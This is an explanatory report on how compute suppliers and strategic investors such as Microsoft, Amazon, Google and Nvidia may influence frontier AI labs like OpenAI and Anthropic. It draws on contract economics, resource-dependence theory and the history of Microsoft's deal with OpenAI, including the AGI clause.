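# How strategic investors and compute partners influence frontier AI labs

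## Who supplies frontier labs with money and computing power, and what do they get in return?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the most capable level. Two of the leading labs, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are not part of a larger technology company. They rent most of the hardware their models run on, mainly from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. All three of those firms have also invested in one or both labs, and all three develop competing models. The other main partners are the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the software and cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

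A compute partner is a company that supplies a lab with chips, data centres or cloud capacity. A strategic investor puts money into a lab and also has a commercial interest in it, as a supplier, customer, distributor or rival. Most of the companies above are both.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have an unusual legal structure, which their founders presented as a way to stop profit from crowding out safety. Dependence on partners could weaken that protection, because a company that can withhold chips or money might also be able to affect when a lab releases a model or how long it tests one first. The evidence is better for Anthropic, which published many of its contracts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has made no such filing, and most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from announcements, court exhibits and its partners' reports.

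### Why a lab cannot pay its own way

Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, and answering each user question takes more processing, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. So a lab pays for computing power, or compute, to train a model and keeps paying for as long as people use it.

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026) and would serve around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, power and money behind AI. Epoch AI put the typical cost of building at $44 billion per gigawatt of server capacity, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity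 actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Chips also age quickly, so the spending recurs. In a later model, Epoch AI estimated that owning and running a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, and its internal forecast for 2027 was in the low double digits of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, 1.9 gigawatts costs about $16 billion a year before the supplier takes any profit. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, against costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. These revenue and cost figures come from Cape Fear Advisors'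 *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter that took them from accounts reported by the journalist Ed Zitron, not from a filing.

Ten gigawatts would cost roughly $440 billion to build. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private stock sale alongside it. At the same cost per gigawatt, the two sums together would build fewer than three gigawatts.

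Labs also have to commit money early. By Epoch AI's count, large sites take between one year and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so a lab must commit well before it knows what its customers will want. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were 251% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025. A bank that finances a long lease has to judge whether such a young company will still be paying near the end of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one remedy, in which an older company that gains from the deal, such as Broadcom or Google, promises to absorb part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop, so that the lenders can rely on its credit history.

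By the middle of 2026, this account fitted Anthropic less well. In the second quarter, its compute and infrastructure expenses fell to 48% of revenue and it made an operating profit of $974 million. It also held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to limit the largest labs in the near term. Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that demand would probably outrun supply and that the limit would be "the availability of compute", according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report. Even a lab with ample cash needs firms that have chips and powered sites to sell, so Anthropic now probably depends on its suppliers more for access to computing capacity than for money.

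### What the contracts contain

A lab that signs a partnership deal is usually buying reserved chips, networking and storage rather than buildings (Axios, *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, 2026). The lab's payments and its partners' investments can each take several forms.

Equity is part-ownership of a company, which gives the holder a claim on its profits and usually a vote. Non-voting stock gives the same claim without the vote. Anthropic has a class of non-voting stock, Class N, held mainly by its strategic business partners. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares on agreed conditions. Until it converts, the holder is a creditor without a shareholder's vote, though the note gains value as the company does. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings, reports that Amazon held every outstanding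 Anthropic note in September 2026.

An investor that runs a cloud can also invest by giving a lab cloud credits, which entitle it to a stated value of computing on the investor's machines. A large announced investment may therefore include little cash, and the lab can use the credits only on that investor's cloud. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) describes Microsoft's original arrangement with OpenAI as a trade of compute for a share of profits. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for Anthropic are similarly restricted. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes cover only the rent on Anthropic's chips and that the agreement rules out any payment in cash.

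A take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. For example, a lab that promises $10 billion a year but needs only $7 billion's worth of capacity still owes the other $3 billion. Anthropic describes such a commitment in its draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total at least $276.2 billion, according to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

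Other terms cover the lab's revenue, its choice of partners and its technology. Under a revenue share, one company pays another a fixed percentage of its sales. Exclusivity is a promise to deal with only one partner, for instance by buying all cloud capacity from it or letting no other firm resell the models. An intellectual property licence lets a partner use technology that the lab still owns, which can include the trained models and the code behind them. A broad licence gives the partner more bargaining power in a dispute, because it can keep selling the models. OpenAI has granted Microsoft all of these terms at various times. Until April 2026, an "AGI clause" also made some of Microsoft's rights and payments depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence.

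### Who has ties to whom

Suppliers get large customers who cannot easily leave, and cloud providers also get a product to resell. Suppliers that hold shares in a lab gain when its value rises, sometimes by more than the supply contract is worth. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and stock at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors compared that figure with the minimum of $110.0 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Siegler also calls the stakes hedges on the technology companies' own AI work. If Google's or Amazon's models fall behind, that company still owns part of a competitor that has kept up.

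Holdings in OpenAI are harder to determine. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at about 27%, though that figure may not account for the shares OpenAI sold in 2026. SoftBank reported in November that it had invested a total of $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13%, according to *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), from the Chinese business site 每经网. OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Oracle has a supply contract with OpenAI, which the market newsletter AIStockWire values at about $300 billion in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), but OpenAI has filed nothing that would confirm that amount.

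| Partner | Lab | Kind of tie at the end of 2026 | Builds rival models? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Shareholder (about 27%), cloud supplier, distributor | Yes | Pritchard; Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Holder of Class N stock, cloud supplier, distributor | Yes | Anthropic; KSL |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Holder of convertible notes and non-voting stock (September 2026), cloud and chip supplier, distributor | Yes | Cape Fear Advisors; KSL |
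| Amazon | OpenAI | Investor ($50 billion announced), cloud supplier, distributor | Yes | OpenAI; Epoch AI |
| Google | Anthropic | Holder of Class N stock, cloud and chip supplier, distributor, backer of data-centre rent | Yes | Anthropic; Epoch AI |
| Google | OpenAI | Cloud supplier | Yes | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Investor ($30 billion announced), chip supplier | Open models, mainly to support chip sales | OpenAI |
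| Nvidia | Anthropic | Holder of Class N stock, maker of chips that Anthropic rents from others | As above | Anthropic; KSL |
| AMD | Anthropic | Holder of Class N stock, chip supplier | No frontier model | Anthropic; KSL |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | Holder of Class N stock, chip lessor, lender | No | Anthropic; Rijo |
| Broadcom | OpenAI | Partner in a planned chip-financing platform | No | Epoch AI |
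| Oracle | OpenAI | Supplier of data-centre capacity (about $300 billion) | No frontier model | AIStockWire |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | Shareholder (about 13%), shares the cost of the Stargate data centres | No frontier model | 每经网; KSL |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Landlord of computing capacity | Yes, through xAI | Epoch AI; Cape Fear Advisors |

Four of these nine partners (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and SpaceX) sell computing capacity to a lab while developing models that compete with the lab's. Anthropic warned investors that the many roles of Amazon, Google and Microsoft create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. The chipmakers have a simpler interest because they gain whenever any lab buys more chips. AMD also has a supply contract with OpenAI.

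### Labs inside a larger company

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend much less on outsiders because their parent companies own so many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google held around a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Meta roughly a tenth. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and DeepMind shares the rest with internal uses such as recommender systems. Meta divides its chips between its lab and the software that ranks posts and advertisements. DeepMind therefore competes for chips with paying customers and other Google products, and Google's executives decide how to allocate them.

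Labs owned by a larger company also face commercial pressure, but it comes from the owner, through budgets and instructions that nobody files with a regulator. This pressure may well be stronger than an outside investor's, because Google can replace DeepMind's leaders or change its goals outright, whereas Amazon has to rely on terms that Anthropic accepted. xAI is an unusual case because its owner, SpaceX, agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

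Independent labs also have legal protections that a division of a larger company lacks. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and adds a duty to consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The directors decide how to balance these interests, so the result depends a good deal on who chooses the directors.

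Anthropic and OpenAI each have a mission body, an institution whose job is to hold the lab to its purpose. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the commercial company. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, while the Foundation held shares and share rights in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

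### Five routes of influence

Partners can affect a lab's decisions through supply, money, votes and information, distribution, and expected returns.

The most obvious influence comes from controlling supply. A firm that provides chips or data centres can deliver late, charge more at renewal or serve another customer first. Anthropic told investors that its business could suffer if suppliers curtailed, repriced or ended its access to compute. An investor can influence a lab by attaching conditions to its money, such as withholding an instalment until the lab meets a target. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on such targets, including revenue.

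Investors get votes and information through their shares or through rights they negotiate alongside them. These include the power to elect directors or veto a sale, a board observer seat, and access to the company's finances and plans. The size of a stake is a poor guide to which rights an investor has. Pritchard puts Microsoft's holding in OpenAI slightly above the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, yet only the Foundation appoints the board. An investor with no vote can still obtain information by contract.

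Cloud providers resell the labs' models to their own customers. As resellers, they may influence which safeguards apply and how much the labs learn about misuse.

A partner's expected returns can influence a lab even if the partner does nothing. Investors who bought in at a high valuation need the lab to grow to earn their money back, and its managers know they will need those investors again. The managers might shorten a round of testing or release a model a month sooner, even if no one asks them to. No contract would record such a decision, so evidence for it has to come from sources such as internal documents, release timing and staff testimony.

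## How can a partner influence a lab that it does not control?

Amazon cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive or order its researchers to cut a test short, but it does control its own data centres, which Anthropic needs. Economists and sociologists have studied this kind of influence for decades, mostly in industries unrelated to AI. Economists start with what contracts leave unspecified, while sociologists start with one organisation's dependence on another's resources.

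### What the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided the rights over an asset, such as a machine or a building, into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the others and belong to the asset's owner. Residual rights matter because no contract can cover every future event. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and later wants more. If the contract doesn't cover a further print run, the owner of the press decides whether to allow it. The two will probably strike a deal, since both can gain from it, but a printer who owns the press can refuse and therefore gets more of the gain.

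A contract for computing capacity can fix prices and minimum quantities years ahead, but it cannot as easily settle who gets the first chips of a new generation or which customer waits when a site opens late. If the contract doesn't cover these questions, the owner of the data centre decides them.

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduced the owner's residual rights to one, the right to keep others from using the asset. They showed that this right can change people's behaviour before anyone exercises it. In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that a rich passenger will value at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the passenger. An even three-way split would give the chef only 80, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef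 can do without the skipper, expects half of the 240, or 120, and learns it. Similarly, a lab that will have to negotiate with a cloud provider next year has a reason to improve its standing with that provider now, for example by adapting its software to the provider's chips.

Hart and Moore also distinguished control over an asset from a claim on its profits, which a firm can obtain by contract alone. Nvidia's Class N stock gives it a claim on Anthropic's profits. As a landlord, SpaceX would control buildings that Anthropic needs, even if it owned no Anthropic shares.

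Hart and Moore point out, however, that an owner can dismiss individual workers, while a firm that only has a contract with another firm can do no more than stop dealing with it. An outside partner therefore has no direct way to remove one cautious safety manager from a lab. It can cut back its dealings with the lab as a whole, but then the partner usually loses business too.

### Hold-up

Hold-up is the use of another party's dependence to extract better terms after that party has committed itself. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), explains it with a power plant built beside a coal mine. The plant's owner signs a long contract for coal, but the contract does not define purity because coal can contain too many impurities to list. Ten years later, the ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine's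 owner may be within its rights to supply it. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, and the plant's owner has little choice but to pay because bringing coal from another mine would be very expensive.

In Hart's account, the plant's owner anticipates this and can respond by building the plant midway between several mines or by buying the mine. The first option raises transport costs but leaves the plant with other suppliers. Anthropic's use of several clouds resembles that option. Running models on different kinds of chip takes extra engineering work, but it means no single supplier can stop the company's business.

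Hart's mine owner wants a higher price. A compute partner in the same position could instead ask for, say, an earlier release date or exclusive access to a model. But it will often prefer money, because a lower safety standard might harm its own customers. A price increase is therefore weak evidence that a supplier has interfered with safety.

### How much a threat is worth

Suppose a partner threatens to withhold computing capacity unless a lab releases a model now. If the lab refuses and the partner carries out the threat, the lab can either do without the capacity and lose its value, V, or replace it at a full cost of R. A sensible lab will choose the smaller loss, so the most it can lose is min(V, R). The lab should delay the release only if the benefit of delaying, minus the ordinary cost of delay, is greater than that loss.

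A lab might value a safety delay at $8 billion and lose $5 billion in sales by delaying. Without a threat, it delays and comes out $3 billion ahead by its own estimate. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the lab's choice changes with its alternatives.

| Situation | Loss if the lab refuses | Net result of delaying | What the lab does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0 | +3 | Delays |
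| A sole supplier threatens to withhold capacity worth 12 | 12 | −9 | Gives way |
| The lab can replace the capacity at once for 2 | 2 | +1 | Delays |
| Replacement costs 2, but comes after the lab has lost half the capacity's value | 8 | −5 | Gives way |

The supplier makes the same threat in the last three rows, and only the lab's outside option differs. The last row matters in practice because large data centres take years to build. A lab may find another supplier at a good price and still lose months of service, so R must include what the lab loses while it waits.

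The lab might also doubt the threat. If it sees a one-in-four chance that a sole supplier would really withhold the capacity, its expected loss is a quarter of $12 billion, or $3 billion, which equals the cost of delaying. If it thinks the chance is higher, it gives way. A supplier that breaks a firm promise to deliver may owe damages in court, which makes it less likely to carry out the threat. It runs less legal risk when a contract is up for renewal, or when the lab wants capacity that it has not yet reserved.

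A lab can also buy a partner's consent. If the delay costs the partner $2 billion, the lab could pay it $2.5 billion, and both would be better off than with an immediate release. If the delay costs the partner $4 billion, the lab would not be willing to pay enough. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides can see all the relevant facts and can renegotiate at no cost, so they always reach the arrangement with the largest joint gain. On that assumption, hold-up makes safety more expensive for the lab but does not prevent it when the lab values it enough. The public takes no part in the negotiation, though, so harm to outsiders affects the outcome only as far as the lab or the partner chooses to consider it.

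### When investors gain control

Many founders do not have the money to buy an investor's consent. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies an entrepreneur with no wealth who cares about more than profit, and a wealthy investor who cares only about profit. If the entrepreneur controls the company, the investor may never get an adequate return and so may refuse to invest. If the investor controls it, he may pursue profit in ways that destroy what the entrepreneur values, and the entrepreneur cannot afford to pay him to stop. Under certain assumptions, the best arrangement is for the entrepreneur to keep control while the company is doing well and for the investor to take over when it is doing badly. An ordinary loan works roughly like this, because lenders gain power over a company when it defaults.

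Hart cites evidence from the economists Kaplan and Strömberg, who examined venture capital deals in information technology, software and telecommunications. The contracts often gave the investor control of the board or the votes if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. Investors gave up most of their control rights when a company did very well.

This model does not fit safety well. The entrepreneur's non-financial rewards are private, such as the satisfaction of being in charge, whereas safety mainly benefits other people. An investor who looks only at profit would ignore both, but a real investor may care about safety for fear that an accident will destroy the value of its shares. An earlier version of the model, in which the entrepreneur and the investor disagreed about which investments would succeed, may suit AI labs better, because a lab and its investors can both want a safe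 product and disagree about whether the current one is safe enough. In Bolton (2014), *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, one of the two economists recalls that they started with this version and dropped it after "almost unanimous advice" from colleagues.

If the model is right, investors' influence should be strongest when a lab runs short of money. A long safety delay could cause such a shortage by cutting revenue. Bolton notes that an entrepreneur may do well to build up cash, which can help win the investor's agreement to a project the entrepreneur values. Anthropic has large cash reserves, unlike the founder in Aghion and Bolton's model, who has no money.

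There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the model. Bolton calls it too abstract to be a practical tool and describes its idea of private benefits as "somewhat vague". A later comment on the original paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the main result holds only under an additional condition.

### Resource dependence

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory, argued that outsiders who supply what an organisation needs can constrain what it does. The theory rests on the sociologist Richard Emerson's earlier idea that A has power over B to the extent that B wants something A controls and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

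TheorizeIt's reference page *Resource dependency theory* lists three conditions that determine how dependent an organisation is: the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over it and the alternatives available. A resource can be important even if it costs little. An office spends only a small part of its budget on electricity but cannot work without it. Discretion is the freedom to decide who gets the resource and on what terms. It overlaps with Grossman and Hart's residual rights, because every binding promise in a contract reduces it. Computing power is almost certainly important to a frontier lab. The supplier's discretion and the lab's alternatives vary from one contract to the next, and they change as contracts expire and new data centres open.

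Pfeffer and Salancik also considered organisations that depend on several others at once. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) stresses that partners often want incompatible things, and that an organisation that satisfies one limits what it can do for the rest. This can give a lab grounds to refuse a partner's demand. If Google wanted exclusive access to a model, for example, Anthropic could point to its obligations to Amazon. Having several partners protects a lab much less against a demand that they all share. If a lab leaves one partner because that partner insists on faster growth, the next may insist on it too.

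The bargaining example leaves out how giving in affects later disputes. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that an organisation that complies encourages further demands, because others take past success as a sign that pressure works. In the example, a lab that always gives way to the sole supplier forgoes $3 billion each time. If a single refusal would end the demands, and the supplier would then restore the capacity, a lab that expects five or more such disputes does better to refuse the first and lose $9 billion.

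An organisation can also reduce its dependence. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, rank the ways to do this by how much they limit the organisation's freedom. Finding other suppliers limits it least, followed by forming an alliance, giving the supplier a board seat, and merging. A lab that takes investment from its cloud provider forms an alliance with the company it depends on. The provider then has an interest in the lab's survival, and the lab gives up some independence in return.

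Charities exist to serve one group but have long had to meet the conditions of another, their funders (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2006). A lab with a public mission is in much the same position when its compute partners want something that the public does not.

Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Nienhüser judged it well confirmed. Wry and colleagues reviewed every study in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011, and found that most mentioned it only in passing. The studies that used it, chiefly on mergers, alliances and boards, largely supported its predictions. Davis and Cobb object that the book's figures on mergers and shared directors describe whole industries, and that a pattern across industries may not hold for individual firms. More important here, Nienhüser also notes that Pfeffer and Salancik list ways an organisation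 can comply or resist but don't predict when it will choose one or the other. The bargaining rule fills part of that gap, although research on drug development offers a closer test than anything in the book.

### When the partner depends on the lab

Emerson's idea applies in both directions. Davis and Cobb use the example of General Motors, which depended on Fisher Body for car bodies because few other companies could make them in volume. Fisher Body in turn depended on General Motors because it was by far the largest buyer.

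A data-centre company that borrows heavily to build for one lab is in Fisher Body's position. It can walk away before construction starts, but afterwards it has loans to repay and a site that may not suit anyone else as well, so the lab can press for a lower price. Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing, would notice losing OpenAI as a customer. A partner that owns part of a lab has even more at stake. For example, a serious interruption to Anthropic's service would probably reduce the value of the Anthropic notes and stock that Amazon holds.

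The partner's bargaining position depends on its alternatives, chiefly how quickly it could rent the capacity to someone else. If the lab refuses a demand and the partner carries out its threat, the delay hurts the partner too, and its chips may sit idle. The partner might accept this to make its next threat believable, but the lab has good reason to doubt that it will. When computing power is scarce, another customer may take the chips at once, so the partner loses very little by carrying out the threat. A large site can change users, as SpaceX showed when it decided to rent Colossus 1, built for xAI, to Anthropic. A glut would strengthen the labs' position, except where they had already promised to pay for capacity they no longer needed.

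Labs also have leading researchers, whom partners cannot buy outright. Hart observes that buying the coal mine would do the power plant little good if nobody could replace the mine's manager, who could then demand a huge raise. Similarly, a partner that forced a decision on a lab might end up with very little if the lab's leading researchers left as a result.

### Demands, anticipated reactions and shared interests

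A partner makes an explicit demand when it asks for something and attaches a consequence to refusal. Such demands can leave traces in emails, board minutes, contract amendments and witness testimony. The best evidence would show what the lab had planned before the demand, what the partner asked for and what the lab then did. A contractual right to make a demand is much weaker evidence, because the partner may never have used it.

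A partner can influence a lab without making a demand if the lab's managers expect it to object to a delay and therefore propose a shorter one or none at all. Hart and Moore's chef similarly considers a future negotiation when deciding whether to learn a cuisine. Evidence of this influence might include an early draft with a longer testing period, or a memo citing a partner's likely response as the reason for a change. Former staff might also remember ideas that nobody thought worth raising.

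Researchers can also look for anticipated reactions by comparing organisations that depend on a partner to different degrees. Pfeffer and Salancik reported a study in which Israeli managers whose firms sold more of their output to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in a government-created development area. In a second study, American defence contractors that depended more on the government gave more positive replies to women seeking jobs. The American result is harder to interpret, because affirmative action law already required contractors to act. Both results are correlations, so other differences between the firms could explain them. In both studies, the more dependent firms were also more responsive to a public aim, so a partner that cared about safety could in principle use its position to make a lab more careful.

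The equivalent test for a lab would compare its testing periods and safeguards before and after it found a second large supplier. There are only a few frontier labs, and their models, rivals and revenue change within months, so the comparison could suggest an effect but would be unlikely to prove one.

A partner does not need to apply pressure when the lab shares its interests. A lab's managers may shorten a test because they want the revenue themselves or fear that a rival will release first. Internal documents would then give the lab's own reasons, and the lab would behave much the same after it became less dependent on the partner. But shared interests can also result from earlier outside influence. Nienhüser reports that Pfeffer and Salancik saw the choice of executives as the main way outside power enters an organisation. If a lab picks leaders whom investors will fund, those leaders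 may sincerely agree with the investors years later. To detect this, a researcher would need to know whom the lab passed over and why.

A lack of recorded threats is weak evidence that a partner has no influence over a lab. When both sides know the consequences of a refusal, they can settle without anyone mentioning them, so a very powerful partner may leave fewer traces than one that has to argue. Confidentiality clauses hide some of the traces that do exist. The lack of recorded demands is stronger evidence when a court has made a lab hand over its executives' messages about a particular decision, but even then it is much better evidence against explicit demands than against demands the lab anticipated. Critics can also easily attribute any decision they dislike to such anticipation. A convincing claim would identify the proposal that the lab held back and a partner that had both a reason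 to oppose it and a way to penalize the lab.

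## What did Microsoft obtain from OpenAI, and what did the AGI clause do?

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and was its only cloud supplier for several years. The two companies have rewritten their contract several times since 2019. Until April 2026, it included a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The clause was meant to leave OpenAI's nonprofit board in charge of its most powerful technology, whatever its investors wanted.

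Much of the early history comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Musk also sued Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, including emails, slide decks and depositions. Many are exhibits that Musk's side chose to support his claims, so they are a partial record. From October 2025 on, the best sources are the companies' announcements, which summarise the contract but leave out most of its definitions.

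### Bargaining before the first investment

OpenAI first used Amazon's cloud, under a deal for $50 million worth of computing in return for a $10 million commitment. In August 2016, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. He complained that Amazon had become difficult about its terms, particularly the marketing it expected from OpenAI. That November, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would mainly use Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

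A year later, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cost made the idea a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. Microsoft was still unenthusiastic in January 2018. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the processors used for AI. In emails that TechCentral.ie quotes, Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft. But Scott worried that OpenAI might move to Amazon and disparage Azure as it left. At this stage, OpenAI could still change suppliers, and Microsoft could manage without it.

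Scott also noticed early that commercial money might conflict with OpenAI's mission. When he heard in March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he asked colleagues whether its donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Google's progress changed his view of the investment. In a June 2019 email, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted to invest. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI. Microsoft now wanted OpenAI's technology as well as its business, so the licence mattered at least as much as the cloud contract.

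### The 2019 contract

OpenAI had by then created a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit, which let it take outside investment but capped investors' returns. Microsoft committed $1 billion, with an option to add another $1 billion. In return, OpenAI made Azure its exclusive cloud and licensed its technology to Microsoft for commercial use. Fortune (2019) reported that the partnership would focus on AGI. Hood doubted that the profit cap would constrain anyone, because it was so high, and expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure.

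Microsoft also obtained a veto. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to the partners, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Microsoft had no board seat, but it could block the kind of reorganisation that OpenAI needed six years later.

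### More money, and a growing dependence on both sides

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year. Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In October, according to internal notes, Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" the lab, and Nadella said they should think about Musk's view.

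The next investment, of up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021, but the companies did not disclose it until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman told Microsoft's team in an email that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The email is good evidence that OpenAI offered commercial concessions to keep its main funder enthusiastic, but it is not evidence about whether OpenAI would have traded away safety.

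By 2022, further investment from Microsoft depended on a revenue target. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had told her it was important to reach $100 million in revenue to secure Microsoft's continued investment. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. This account of Microsoft's condition comes through Altman, but Murati took notes at the time, and OpenAI's response is consistent with them.

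Nadella was nervous about dependence too. In an April 2022 email, he compared the deal to Microsoft's early partnership with IBM, which had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' software, and wrote that he did not want Microsoft to end up in IBM's position. At the 2026 trial, he called the investment a "one-way door", GeekWire reported. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He therefore wanted access to whatever intellectual property the partnership produced.

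Microsoft committed the $10 billion in January 2023. In a memo to the board that month, Microsoft president Brad Smith projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. A footnote provided for 20% annual increases from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a target in planning documents. Nadella said in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

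When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had enough at stake that it prepared to hire him and his colleagues and gave its opinion on possible new directors.

### How the clause worked

The 36-page 2019 contract became public as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording nearly matches that of OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which states the company's mission.

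OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide that a system met this definition. According to Siegler, Microsoft's licence would then no longer apply, and the board could do whatever it thought best for humanity with the technology, including publishing it or shutting it off.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, software developer Willison (2026) writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". According to GeekWire, Microsoft would have lost only future models. In 2019 OpenAI said it intended to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which fits the narrower reading. Even on that reading, Microsoft could have built its products around OpenAI's models and then had no right to a far better one.

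A profit cap limits what investors earn, but it does not stop an investor with a licence from deploying a dangerous system while earning its capped return. The AGI clause addressed this by excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence, so the board could deny Microsoft access to AGI without having to persuade it first.

It would be hard to tell when AGI had arrived, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of what people earn, and a system might pass one of these tests years before another. In their 2023 agreement, the companies reportedly adopted a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion. This account comes from TechCrunch's summary, quoted by Willison, of a report by The Information, which had seen documents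 that OpenAI distributed to investors.

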